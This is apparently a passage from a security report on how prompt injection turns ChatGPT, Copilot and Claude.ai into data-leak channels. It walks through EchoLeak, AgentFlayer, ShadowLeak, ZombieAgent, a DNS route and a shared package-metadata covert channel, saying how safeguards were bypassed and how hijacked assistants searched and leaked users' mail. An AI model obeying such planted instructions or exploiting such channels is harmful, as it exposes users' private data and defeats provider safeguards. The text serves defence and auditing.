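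The Drive call goes beyond what she literally asked for, but the administrator can trace it to an email and to a line in the answer. The salary search has no such explanation, since she asked only about today's mail and the summary doesn't mention pay. The mail provider independently recorded the same search, so the administrator can be confident that it took place.

An unexplained call may have an innocent cause. For example, one of today's emails might announce a pay review, and the model might have looked for background that it then left out of its answer. To check, the administrator should read the twenty messages and the budget document as the model received them, including any text that a normal display would hide. A sentence telling an assistant to look for salary information would be strong evidence of injection. If nothing in today's content explains the search, the administrator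 should keep the search marked as suspicious.

The administrator also can't tell from the logs whether the four messages left the session. The assistant's log has no later call in this turn, but the results are still in the conversation, and a later turn could send them out. In Check Point's March demonstration, every new message in the chat could trigger another leak. The administrator needs to check the rest of the conversation in the same way, including any code the assistant ran.

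Sometimes the two logs don't match. A read that appears only in the mail provider's log may come from another conversation, a scheduled task or a second ChatGPT account linked to the same mailbox. If the administrator can rule those out, the assistant's log is incomplete, and a call's absence from it is weaker evidence that the call never happened. A call that appears only in the assistant's log may have failed before it reached Gmail, or it may have been a search that the mail log doesn't record.

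Comparing the answer with the mailbox can also reveal omissions. If Gmail returned twenty messages and the summary covers nineteen, the missing message is worth checking, even if every call has an explanation. The deadline attack in the competition worked by leaving a message out. The log would also have recorded a change, because the assistant marked that message as read, which a summary doesn't require.

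A user with a personal account may have only the label and perhaps an activity list. She can still check her sent mail, trash, recently edited or shared files, and new calendar events for changes the assistant made. The Gmail permission that ChatGPT requests doesn't let it bypass the trash when deleting, so a message sent in her name and then deleted may still be in the trash. These checks can't rule out theft, because reading a message may leave no trace that she can see.

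### How much the interface should show

The example depends on records that many users never see, which is a good argument for showing them every action. A user can't question a call she doesn't know about. Even a label shown after the call would let her disconnect Gmail before the next turn, whereas the user in the doctor demonstration had no sign that anything was wrong.

Dziemian and colleagues argue against relying on this. They say most interfaces for such assistants already provide a history of tool calls, but that these histories are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. This is plausible, especially for a task with hundreds of steps, but they did not test it. Their competition scored the answers and did not ask users to find an attack in the history. The office worker's history had only three calls, so it would have been easy to read if she had thought to open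 it.

Providers could record every call in full and show the user a short count for each app. For the office worker, the line might be "Gmail: read 24 messages, 4 of them older than today; sent none". She would see that something was odd and could open the details of those four messages. The software should produce the count from the recorded calls, because injected text could also change a count written by the model.

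Such a line would still miss some attacks. If the hidden task copied only today's twenty messages, the count would match what she expected. The line would also miss commands that run inside the container without passing through the model. The provider has to monitor the container itself to catch those, because neither the user nor her administrator can detect them from a list of tool calls.

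## Checking the routes by which data can leave

To steal what a hidden task finds in the office worker's mail, an attacker needs a way to send it out of the session. A reviewer can check the possible routes by listing every component that can send a request out of the provider's or the user's systems, including those not built to carry data, such as the part of a browser that loads pictures. For each component, the reviewer then identifies who chooses the request's destination and who chooses its content.

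### Destination and content

Even a request that only fetches something can carry information. To load a picture, a browser sends the picture's address to the server that holds it, and the server usually logs the address, including any extra text at the end. If a model writes the address while following an attacker's email, the attacker can choose the server and the text, and the server receives that text when the browser loads the picture.

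| Component | Who sends the request | Who chooses the destination | Who chooses the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | The user's browser, as soon as the image appears | The model, among the sites the provider allows | The model, through the image's address |
| Link in the answer | The user's browser, after a click | The model, among the sites the provider allows | The model, through the link's address |
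| Browsing tool | The provider's servers | The model, within the provider's rules | The model, through the addresses it opens |
| App action that writes or sends | The provider's servers, then the app | The model, unless the user has to approve the recipient | The model, unless the user has to approve the text |
| Name lookup from the container | The container, through DNS servers | The program running there | The program running there |

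Where the table lists the model, the attacker can make the choice if the model follows their text. This is also true where the table lists the container, because the model writes the programs that run in it.

The main difference between a link and an image is that the user has to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put the results into a link as invisible characters. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon stopped displaying links in its business assistant, Amazon Q, to address a similar weakness.

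The most obvious route is an app action, such as the email ChatGPT used to send out the stolen data in Miyamura's calendar demonstration. The user can control this route if the assistant shows her the request before sending it. Check Point Research describes a dialog that does this for Actions, which connect custom GPTs to outside services. The dialog shows where the data will go and what it contains. An attacker may also try to take over the apps without using the victim's own conversation. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Agent Builder that let an attacker create an agent that could use the mail, storage and chat apps an employee had already authorised. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

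The office worker can answer both questions for her apps by looking at their permissions and approval settings. She can't find out which names the container can look up or which sites ChatGPT may load images from, but her administrator can ask OpenAI. A provider can test each component by making it try to send harmless text to a server the provider controls and checking what arrives. The test should include indirect paths, since most of the attacks below used one.

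### EchoLeak and AgentFlayer: images in the answer

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an attacker could use a single email to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their organisation's mail, files and Teams chats. As Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the email covered many workplace topics so that Copilot would retrieve it for many questions. When an employee asked such a question, Copilot followed the email's instructions and wrote the most sensitive information available to it into the address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image automatically.

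Microsoft had several safeguards on this path. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but it missed this email, which read like a request to the human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing one. The last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. It blocked the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the browser's request went to Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server.

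*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft published an advisory on 11 June and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both agreed that the attack needed no privileges and no user interaction, although the employee did have to ask Copilot something.

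Reddy and Gujral also compare defences against each step of the attack. They expect that strict limits on where the browser can send requests would stop the leak, but that labelling outside text would not be enough. They relied on public reports and ran no experiments, so these expectations are untested. Their argument is reasonable, provided that someone has checked what every allowed site does with the requests it receives.

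The security firm Zenity demonstrated a similar route out of ChatGPT in August 2025. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a user uploads a document containing tiny white text and asks for a summary. ChatGPT instead searches her connected Google Drive for API keys (credentials programs use to access other services) and puts them into an image address. The Decoder reported that the user didn't have to upload the document herself. If someone shared it to her Drive, a harmless question about a meeting could lead ChatGPT to it.

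OpenAI had anticipated this use of images, so ChatGPT checked each address before loading an image and refused to load one from Zenity's first server. Zenity then stored an image in Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose addresses passed the check. Anyone can rent storage there and log the requests for their files, so Zenity could read the keys in its log.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI quickly patched the specific flaw, but that other trusted sites could also serve as relays. Tenable, another security firm, got past ChatGPT's link check with Bing tracking links, which forward visitors to other sites. According to ThreatCluster's *Researchers trick ChatGPT into prompt injecting itself*, OpenAI fixed some of what Tenable reported, but other techniques still worked.

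### ShadowLeak: requests from the provider's servers

Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI in June 2025, before Zenity's demonstration became public. The attack used the browsing tool of Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads many sources and writes a report, so it needed no image. In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a user connects Gmail and asks for research on today's emails. Hidden instructions in one email tell Deep Research to find an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the inbox and to open a URL that contains both.

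Radware needed many attempts to make this work. Deep Research refused plain instructions to send personal data, and at first it searched for the attacker's address online instead of opening it. Radware used the model's displayed reasoning to work out how to get further. The final email made the model disguise the data so that later checks would not recognise it. Radware reports that this succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. The figure applies to an email that Radware refined against one product until it worked, so it is a poor guide to how often a less practised attacker would succeed.

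The victim's employer could not have seen this transfer, because it went directly from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. A leak through an image is easier to catch because the request starts on the user's computer, where security software can record it, and passes through the company's network, where a firewall can block it. EchoLeak would have left a trace on the company's network, but it would have been a request to Microsoft Teams, which is common in an office that uses Microsoft 365.

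Radware also found no limit on the browsing tool's destinations comparable to ChatGPT's check on images. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*, Radware published its findings on 18 September.

*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that, after the fix, ChatGPT would open a link only exactly as it had received it. An attacker could still choose the destination, but the model could no longer add the user's data to the address.

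### ZombieAgent: links, memory and spread

Radware got around this rule by using the choice between links to send information. Suppose an email contains two links and an instruction to open one if the user has a meeting today and the other if she doesn't. The assistant changes neither link, but the attacker can tell whether she has a meeting by seeing which one it opens. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker supplied enough ready-made links for ChatGPT to pass on names and other text in this way.

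The instructions could arrive in a file the user gave ChatGPT, or in an email it read when the user asked for something involving Gmail. Radware says the attack could take data from the user's chat history, memories and connected apps, including Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, though its demonstrations focused on Gmail. As in ShadowLeak, the requests came from OpenAI's servers.

Radware also used ChatGPT's Memory to keep the attack going after the first conversation. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by stopping ChatGPT from using Memory in a chat where it had already used a connected app, and from opening an attacker's links from Memory. However, ChatGPT could still read Memory first and use an app afterwards. Radware therefore used a file to plant an instruction in Memory, which told ChatGPT to read a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message and follow the instructions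 in it. The links could then be in the email instead of in Memory.

A second planted instruction told ChatGPT to save any sensitive information the user shared. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering the user, even in new chats. Radware also changed a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. This attack worked without sending any data out.

To spread the attack, the hostile email included instructions for ChatGPT to collect addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same instructions to each address. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues foresaw both this kind of spread and attacks that persist through memory. The attack could only spread through people who had connected a mailbox to ChatGPT and then asked it to do something with their mail. Radware demonstrated the mechanism but gives no figures for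 how far the attack would spread through a real organisation.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced it four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Radware does not say what OpenAI changed or whether the fix removed instructions already in users' memories. Anyone who gave ChatGPT an unfamiliar file before the fix should therefore check their saved memories for such instructions.

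### The DNS route out of the container

Check Point's personal-doctor demonstration used a route that rules about links and images didn't cover. ChatGPT's code container couldn't connect to outside websites, but it could still look up domain names through DNS. When a program looks up a name, DNS servers can pass the query along until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns the domain can run that server and receive data that the program has put in the name, without a direct connection from the container. The replies can carry data back, which is how Check Point's commands reached the container.

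The attack could begin with a prompt that the user copied from a website, perhaps one that promised free premium features. A custom GPT made this easier, because its creator could build in the instructions and the user only had to open it and chat. Creators of custom GPTs normally can't see their users' conversations, but the flaw gave them access. The attack could take messages, text from uploaded files and the model's conclusions. A thief may find a short medical assessment with a name attached more useful than pages of laboratory results.

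OpenAI's safeguards covered the components it expected to send data. ChatGPT's web search was not supposed to carry private chat content, and Actions needed the user's approval. According to Check Point, the platform did not class DNS lookups as sharing data, so it did not ask for approval. The model didn't refuse either, which Check Point attributes to the model treating the container as isolated. Training a model to refuse to send personal data is little help when it doesn't recognise that it is sending any. Check Point doesn't report a separate test of its explanation for the model's behaviour.

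OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem. OpenAI's February fix closed the path to the public internet, but Check Point demonstrated in September that at least one path between sessions was still open.

### Old routes that opened again

A year after EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot again leaked data through an image and a trusted Microsoft site. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the victim clicks a genuine Microsoft link that contains a prompt, and Copilot runs the prompt as if she had typed it. Copilot searches her mail and starts to write an answer containing an image. Microsoft's safeguard made such images harmless only once the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The content security policy allowed requests to Bing, and one of Bing's functions fetched the attacker's address.

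The Next Web reports that Microsoft registered the flaw on 4 June and rated it critical. Microsoft has since fixed it. Varonis advises companies to treat any allowed site that fetches addresses on request as a possible route for data to leave.

A site can leak data without fetching anything. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on Superhuman AI, a mail assistant that allowed images from a Google domain. The same domain hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in a request, so an attacker's form could collect the contents of dozens of private emails. Superhuman fixed this too. A provider that keeps a list of allowed sites therefore has to check what each site does with a request, and check again when the site adds features.

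The page that displays the chat also needs checking. ChatGPT can preview a web page from code in a conversation, and the preview is supposed to isolate that code. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes how Check Point used pop-up windows to escape this isolation, even in Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's restricted setting for sensitive work. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported the flaw in November. Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) states that the flaw was in the desktop app and that OpenAI fixed it on 18 September.

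*Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (Infobae, 2026) describes another flaw, which OpenAI had fixed by 26 October 2026. The security firm Parameter found that opening a shared conversation could run an attacker's code in the victim's browser. The code could read the victim's private chats and send extracts to an outside server. The attack didn't use prompt injection or depend on the model's behaviour, so a better-trained model would not have helped.

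### The main cases compared

| Case | Way in | Access used | Route out | User's part | Fix | What the fix left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Organisation's mail, files and chats | Image, relayed by a Teams service | Ask Copilot a question | Microsoft's servers, May 2025 | Other allowed sites that fetch addresses, as in SearchLeak |
| AgentFlayer, ChatGPT | Document | Google Drive | Image in Azure storage | Upload the document, or ask a question that leads to it | Patch for the specific flaw, 2025 | Other trusted sites, such as Bing's tracking links |
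| ShadowLeak, Deep Research | Email | Gmail | Browsing tool | Ask for research on her mail | Early August 2025; ChatGPT stops altering links | Choice among ready-made links |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Email or file | Connected apps, chats and memories | Browsing tool, with unaltered links | Ask about mail, or share a file | 16 December 2025, details not public | Routes that use no links, such as DNS |
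| DNS route, ChatGPT | Pasted prompt or custom GPT | Messages, files and the model's conclusions | Name lookups from the container | Paste the prompt, or use the GPT | 20 February 2026 | Transfers between accounts inside OpenAI's systems |

### What the companies that found them demonstrated

Firms that sell security products found all five of these flaws. They have a commercial reason to make a flaw sound alarming, and several of their write-ups advertise a product. But the flaws are well established, because the firms showed working attacks and Microsoft or OpenAI fixed the flaws. Bugcrowd also reproduced the ZombieAgent attack before OpenAI fixed it.

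The demonstrations don't show how often criminals used these routes, or how often an attack would work on users with different settings and habits. The researchers chose the data to steal and could keep adjusting an attack until it succeeded. Microsoft reported no known malicious use of EchoLeak, and Check Point reported none of the DNS route. For routes that run through a provider's servers, the provider's records would be the best place to look for such use.

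The write-ups also give buyers little reason to believe that the firms' products would have stopped the attacks. Ravia recommends Aim's guardrails, and Check Point recommends an extra layer of security that includes network monitoring, but neither reports testing its product against the attack it found. Monitoring the customer's network would not have revealed the DNS lookups, which came from OpenAI's container. A product that inspects what employees type might have caught a hostile prompt that someone pasted in, but it would not have detected the instructions inside a custom GPT, which were already on OpenAI's servers.

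## Checking for hidden channels between accounts

Closing the DNS route didn't end the risk, because stolen data doesn't have to reach the public internet. Anyone can open a ChatGPT account, so an attacker can collect the data inside OpenAI's systems if something there carries information from the victim's session to the attacker's. A path like this between accounts that the provider means to keep separate is called a cross-account channel.

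Check Point found a hidden channel between accounts in June 2026, according to CNews, and published the finding on 8 September as *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*. Check Point Research's *AI Research* page credits the work to Alexey Bukhteyev. Users and administrators can't see a provider's internal services, so the provider has to do most of the work of finding these channels.

### The package service that the containers shared

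The containers Check Point examined couldn't connect directly to the internet or to each other. But code often depends on software packages written by others, such as a library for reading spreadsheets, so OpenAI let the containers reach an internal installation of JFrog Artifactory, a commercial product that stores packages and supplies them on request. This design is reasonable because one internal service is easier to control than downloads from anywhere on the internet.

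Artifactory also lets people attach metadata to a stored item as properties, each with a name and a value, to record something like whether anyone has reviewed it. The containers only needed to fetch packages, but IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the access OpenAI had given them also let them change certain properties. Because containers from different accounts used the same installation, one account's container could write a value that another's could read.

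Check Point confirmed this by using one account to add a test property to a stored file and a second account to read it moments later. The test didn't need another password or higher privileges. TechRadar reports that one container could also split data too long for a single property across several properties, and the other container could put it back together.

Two sessions could use these properties to exchange messages. The attacker's session would write a task in a prearranged property. The victim's session would read the task, carry it out and write the result in another property, where the attacker's session would collect it. The two containers never connected to each other, and eSecurity Planet notes that the attacker didn't need a server to receive the data. Someone checking the containers' traffic for unfamiliar destinations would have found only requests to OpenAI's package service.

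### What the attacker had to plant first

The shared properties did not give an attacker access to anyone's account, and IlSoftware.it stresses that an attacker couldn't simply choose a ChatGPT account and read its Gmail. The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session that told ChatGPT to check the agreed property and carry out any task it found there. Without that instruction, nothing would have prompted ChatGPT to look for tasks in the property.

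According to eSecurity Planet, the victim could bring in this instruction by pasting a hostile prompt, continuing a shared conversation that contained it, or using a custom GPT that had it in its configuration. The hidden task started only when the victim sent a message, so opening the shared conversation was not enough. All three methods require more from the victim than Miyamura's calendar attack, in which the hostile text arrived without the victim doing anything. An email or shared document might have worked too, since its text also reaches the model, but Check Point didn't describe either method.

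Suppose the office worker uses a custom GPT that tidies up meeting notes, and its creator has included the attacker's instruction. She pastes in her notes and gets back a clean version. In the same turn, ChatGPT reads the attacker's task from the package service, searches her Gmail and writes what it finds to another property. In Check Point's demonstration, the only sign of this was the small "Talked to Gmail" label.

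The attacker only has to plant an instruction telling ChatGPT where to look for a task, and can then write the task later and base the next one on the previous result. In ShadowLeak, by contrast, Radware had to put everything it wanted from the inbox into one email in advance. With a two-way channel, an attacker could ask for a list of subject lines, see one about salaries and then request that message. Each step would still require the victim to send another message, or something else to start a new turn. An instruction saved in memory might keep this going in later conversations, but Check Point's methods didn't require one.

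InfoCom's *Έρευνα της Check Point αποκαλύπτει κρυφό κανάλι στο ChatGPT* (2026) uses Check Point's term "coerced insider" for an assistant in this position. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or malware, because the assistant already has the necessary access, as Hardy's compiler did.

Check Point demonstrated the theft with Gmail and named Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub as other services an attacker might reach. As in the earlier attacks, how much the attacker could take depended on the victim's connected apps and approval settings. Disconnecting every app would have limited the damage but not prevented it, because the session could still contain uploaded files and the conversation.

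The demonstration is stronger evidence for the channel than for the hijacking. Ordinary software stored and returned the properties, so a container that could read one would probably be able to do so again later. The hijacking depended on the model behind the victim's ChatGPT following a planted instruction, and a model may follow one wording but not another.

### How OpenAI closed the channel

The channel no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the Artifactory installation. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) presents the retirement as OpenAI's response to the report. CNews and eSecurity Planet mention the retirement without saying what prompted it. Users did not have to do anything.

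Retiring the service removed this channel, but any container that installs packages still has to get them from somewhere. If OpenAI has a replacement, outsiders can't tell from the retirement alone whether it isolates accounts from each other. Mynavi News also points out that the fix doesn't prevent attackers from misusing an assistant's permissions in other ways.

InfoCom notes that a shared internal service also became an unintended means of communication in the incident OpenAI reported in August 2026, although the technical mechanism differed. An abstract for a talk at AppSec Day Israel on 6 October 2026 claims another way to move data from one ChatGPT customer to another, but the abstract alone doesn't show that it worked.

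### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied leaks of this kind since the days when many customers shared one large computer. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program someone else wrote and wants it processed without any of it reaching the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

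Even if messages between the program and its owner are blocked, the program can pass information in many other ways. It could write the data to a file that the owner can read, or encode it in the bill for its services. It could also signal by repeatedly locking and releasing a file while the owner checks whether the file is available. Even without a file, it could make the computer alternately busy and idle, and the owner could read the message from changes in their own program's speed.

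Lampson used "covert channels" for paths "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the computer. He treated storage, including files, separately. Package metadata might count as storage under his narrow definition, because people do put information there. Later writers use the term more broadly, and the September case fits that broader sense because nobody designed the metadata to carry messages between accounts.

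One of Lampson's solutions was total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program. A container that needs packages can't work like that. For less strict cases, he proposed that the customer must either trust or confine any program that a confined program calls. This rule applies to the package service. OpenAI restricted the containers' connections, but that was not enough because the service they called accepted data from one account and showed it to another.

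Richard Kemmerer set out the conditions for a leak through shared storage in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983). The sender and receiver must both have access to the same property of a shared resource. The sender must be able to change that property, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. They also need a way to start the exchange and keep its steps in order. A provider can close the channel by removing any one of these four conditions.

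| Condition | In the September case | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have access to the same thing | Containers in both accounts reached the same package metadata | Give each account or session its own copy |
| The sender can change it | Containers could edit some properties | Let containers read but not edit |
| The receiver can detect the change | Containers in other accounts could read the new value | Hide the properties from containers |
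| Something starts and orders the exchange | The planted instruction told the victim's session where to look | Stop the model from following the instruction |

The last row shows why the attack needed both prompt injection and an isolation flaw. An attacker who owns both accounts gains little from a secret channel between them, since he could send an email from one to the other. The channel becomes dangerous when one account holds someone else's data and prompt injection makes its assistant follow the attacker's instructions.

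The first three conditions are also much easier to guarantee than the last, because software can block every attempt to edit a property, but no training makes a model refuse every hostile instruction.

### A file service that delivered to the wrong account

Data can also pass between accounts through a service that works as intended. In *Claude Pirate* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with Claude.ai, Anthropic's hosted assistant. Claude's code container could reach a list of approved sites, including Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access Anthropic's services. Developers can upload files through the API and retrieve them later.

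Rehberger planted an instruction that made Claude copy text from the user's earlier chats into a file and upload it. The upload used Rehberger's own key, so Anthropic's service correctly placed the file in his account. Anthropic first closed his report as a model safety issue, but within a week it accepted that this kind of data theft was a security vulnerability.

In March 2026 the security firm Oasis Security used the same file service in a longer attack chain, which it named Claudy Day. The victim followed a link that opened Claude.ai with a message already typed in. Part of the message was invisible, and when the victim sent it, Claude searched earlier conversations for sensitive information and uploaded what it found to the attacker's account. Oasis reported that Anthropic had fixed the flaw that hid the text and was still working on the other parts.

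In both the ChatGPT and the Claude.ai attacks, the data moved from one customer to another through the provider's own systems rather than an outside server, but the faults were different. OpenAI's package service accepted messages that it did not need to carry. Anthropic's file service was meant to accept files, but the container should not have been able to send them to a stranger's account.

Making the file service read-only would therefore have broken a feature that developers use. Instead, the provider needs to tie the container's access to the user's own account. Software between the container and the API can check whose key a request uses and reject any key that belongs to someone else. If the product doesn't need to call the API from a container, the provider can remove the API from the list of approved sites.

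### Filling in a shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's method gives a provider a systematic way to look for covert channels. The provider lists every resource that different customers' sessions share and every operation a session can perform on it, then marks whether each operation can change the resource, observe it or both. The list should be based on the access that containers actually have in the running system. In the September case, a list based on what the containers were supposed to do would have shown only package downloads.

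Here is a matrix for an imaginary provider whose containers can download packages, view their details, edit their metadata and look up domain names. All customers' containers have the same access. The last column covers people outside the provider's systems.

| Shared resource | Download a package | View package details | Edit package metadata | Look up a domain name | People outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
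| Package files | Observe | – | – | – | Change, by publishing a package |
| Package metadata | – | Observe | Change | – | – |
| Download counter | Change | Observe | – | – | – |
| Package cache | Change and observe | – | – | – | – |
| DNS cache | – | – | – | Change and observe | – |
| Queries to an outside DNS server | – | – | – | Change | Observe and reply |

A row that contains both "change" and "observe" is a possible channel. The package files can carry information only inwards. Someone outside could publish a package containing text for a hijacked session to read, but a container can't alter the file to send back a result. The metadata row describes the September case, in which any session could send or receive.

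The download counter is easier to miss because containers can't edit it directly. But downloading a package raises the count, and any other container can see it. Two sessions could agree that an increase during a particular minute means "yes" and no increase means "no". If a provider stopped containers from editing metadata but still showed them the counter, the faster channel would be closed but this slower one would still work.

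The caches hold copies of recent results. If nobody has recently requested a package, the service must fetch it from elsewhere, which takes longer than supplying a stored copy. One session can send a signal by downloading a package, and another can detect it by timing its own download of the same package. This is a timing channel, in which the receiver gets information from how long an operation takes. The receiver's download also caches the package, so the two sessions can't use it for another signal until the cache drops it. A DNS cache can similarly leak information about which names other sessions have looked up.

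The final row is the route Check Point Research demonstrated in March. A matrix that covered only the containers would not have shown this route, because none of them can read an outside DNS server's records.

Kemmerer's method also covers indirect observation. Suppose the provider hides package metadata from containers but lets them search for packages using an index built from that metadata. A session can still learn what another session wrote to the metadata by checking which packages its search returns. The provider must therefore add "observe" to the metadata row under the search operation, and repeat this step until no new entries appear.

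Not every row with both marks is a security problem. Kemmerer tells the analyst to set aside cases where the two sides already have a legitimate channel, where the receiver can't learn anything useful, or where the sender and receiver are the same process. The Claude.ai attacks show the danger of dismissing legitimate channels too quickly. An analyst might cross off the file service because it is meant to carry files. The provider should also check who can choose the receiving account for every legitimate channel.

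The method can only find channels in resources that someone has listed. Modern services have many layers, and an engineer who knows the package service may not know how the logging system or the storage disks work. So a provider should test the matrix with two accounts that it controls. It uses one account to try to change each resource to a harmless test value, and the other to look for any difference. Check Point's test property was this kind of check. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another way of making the change might work.

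The provider should repeat the test whenever it adds or updates a service or changes what containers may do. Packaged software like Artifactory has many functions that an installation doesn't need, and an update can add more. The provider should also run the test in the same kind of container that customers use, since an engineer's account may have different permissions.

### Removing, separating or restricting the shared resource

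The surest remedy is to remove the shared resource, as OpenAI did when it retired the installation. Providers can also remove a single function. The imaginary provider can hide the download counter from its containers, which don't need it. It can also block all DNS lookups if the containers can reach the package service without them. If they need a few internal names, the provider can use a DNS server that answers only for those names and never forwards queries outside, which closes the route to an attacker's domain.

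If sessions need a resource, the provider can give each account its own copy. Package files are large and identical for everyone, so the provider can save storage by keeping one shared set that no container can change and putting anything a session writes in a private area. A session can then edit metadata without any other customer's session seeing the changes.

The provider also has to decide whether isolating accounts from each other is enough. In February 2024 Rehberger reported that all the custom GPTs a person used in ChatGPT shared one code container. OpenAI kept different users' containers apart, but within one account a GPT could read and overwrite files that the user had given to another GPT. If the office worker analysed a salary spreadsheet with her own private GPT and later tried a stranger's, the stranger's GPT could have accessed the spreadsheet.

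Separation by account wouldn't stop that, because both GPTs run in the same account. A separate container and private storage for each session would. The provider would have to pay for more containers, and users would have to upload a file again to use it in another session. Someone who deliberately moves files between two GPTs may find that annoying, so the provider could offer a button for sharing a file between sessions. Only the user should be able to use that button, not the GPTs.

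Making a resource read-only is often the simplest remedy. It would have been enough for the metadata in the September case, because fetching a package doesn't require editing its properties. The provider should enforce this through the container's access permissions, because an instruction telling the model not to edit metadata wouldn't stop an attacker who controls what the model does.

Read-only access doesn't help with the cache, since a download changes what the cache contains. The imaginary provider could choose a set of approved packages and load them all before any session starts. Every download would then come from the cache, and its speed would no longer depend on whether another customer had requested the package. Users would lose access to packages outside the set. A separate cache for each account would keep those packages available but make each account's first download of a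 package slower.

Monitoring can support any of these measures. If containers have no legitimate reason to edit package metadata, the provider can treat a single attempt as a warning, even if the service refuses it. That is easier than judging whether a Gmail search was suspicious, because many honest requests lead to one. The download counter and the caches are harder to monitor because ordinary downloads would carry the message.

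### Why slowing a channel doesn't protect short secrets

A provider that can't close a channel can try to slow it down. It might limit how often a session can download packages, or add random delays that make it harder for the receiver to tell a cached package from a new one. The time an attacker needs is the length of the secret in bits divided by the number of bits the channel carries per second.

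A channel that carries 1 bit per second takes 256 seconds, or a little over four minutes, to send a 256-bit encryption key, which is a common size. At a tenth of that speed, the theft takes about 43 minutes. The table compares the key with a six-digit login code, an email of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each, and a mailbox of 100 megabytes.

| Data | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 0.1 bits per second |
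|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit login code | 20 | 20 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 42 minutes 40 seconds |
| Email | 16,000 | 4 hours 27 minutes | Almost 2 days |
| Mailbox | 800 million | 25 years | 250 years |

Slowing the channel protects the whole mailbox very well but barely protects the key. The login code might expire before it arrives, although many codes remain valid for more than three minutes. A long research task can run for more than four minutes, so the attacker may get the key in a single turn.

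A slow channel is also more useful with a hijacked assistant than with a simple program. A program that copies a mailbox from beginning to end might take years to reach anything valuable. A hijacked assistant can search the mailbox, find an old salary negotiation and send only the agreed figure, which fits in about 20 bits if it is below a million. The attacker could also ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company plans to close an office, and receive the answer in one bit.

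Random delays don't change this very much. If they make the receiver misread one bit in ten at random, the channel can carry at most about 0.53 bits of reliable information for each bit sent. The sender has to include extra bits for correcting errors, so the 256-bit key would take at least about eight minutes at one transmitted bit per second. Only very heavy noise would make a short secret impractical to send, and that much noise may also disrupt the service for honest users.

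Older security standards accepted slow channels more readily. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) considered a covert channel bandwidth below 1 bit per second acceptable in most environments, and one above 100 bits per second high. These thresholds made some sense when the main worry was leaking large documents. Ira Moskowitz and Myong Kang argued in *Covert Channels – Here to Stay?* (1994) that speed alone is a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker may need only a short message.

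A limit on the total amount a session can send is more useful than a limit on speed, but it has to be very strict. Suppose the imaginary provider lets each session download only ten packages from a catalogue of 1,000, and another session can find out which ten it chose. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible selections, so the choice can carry up to 78 bits, enough for a random 12-character password of letters and digits, which needs about 71. A real channel would probably carry less, but the provider still can't assume that ten downloads are harmless.

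To protect secrets such as keys and passwords, the provider should therefore close the channels it can and limit the rest. It can also keep its own secrets out of containers, so that a hijacked session has fewer to send. It has less control over the secrets in users' files and mail.

### What an administrator can ask the provider

The office worker's administrator can't fill in the matrix, but can ask the provider who has filled it in. An assurance that "containers are isolated" doesn't rule out a hidden channel, because the containers in the September case couldn't connect to each other either. Better questions are which internal services different customers' containers can use, and whether one customer's container can change anything there that another customer's container can observe.

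The administrator should also ask whether the provider separates data by workspace, account or session. A company whose employees use custom GPTs from outside authors needs separation by session, as Rehberger's 2024 finding illustrates. If containers can reach the provider's own file or developer services, the administrator should ask what stops a container from using another customer's account there.

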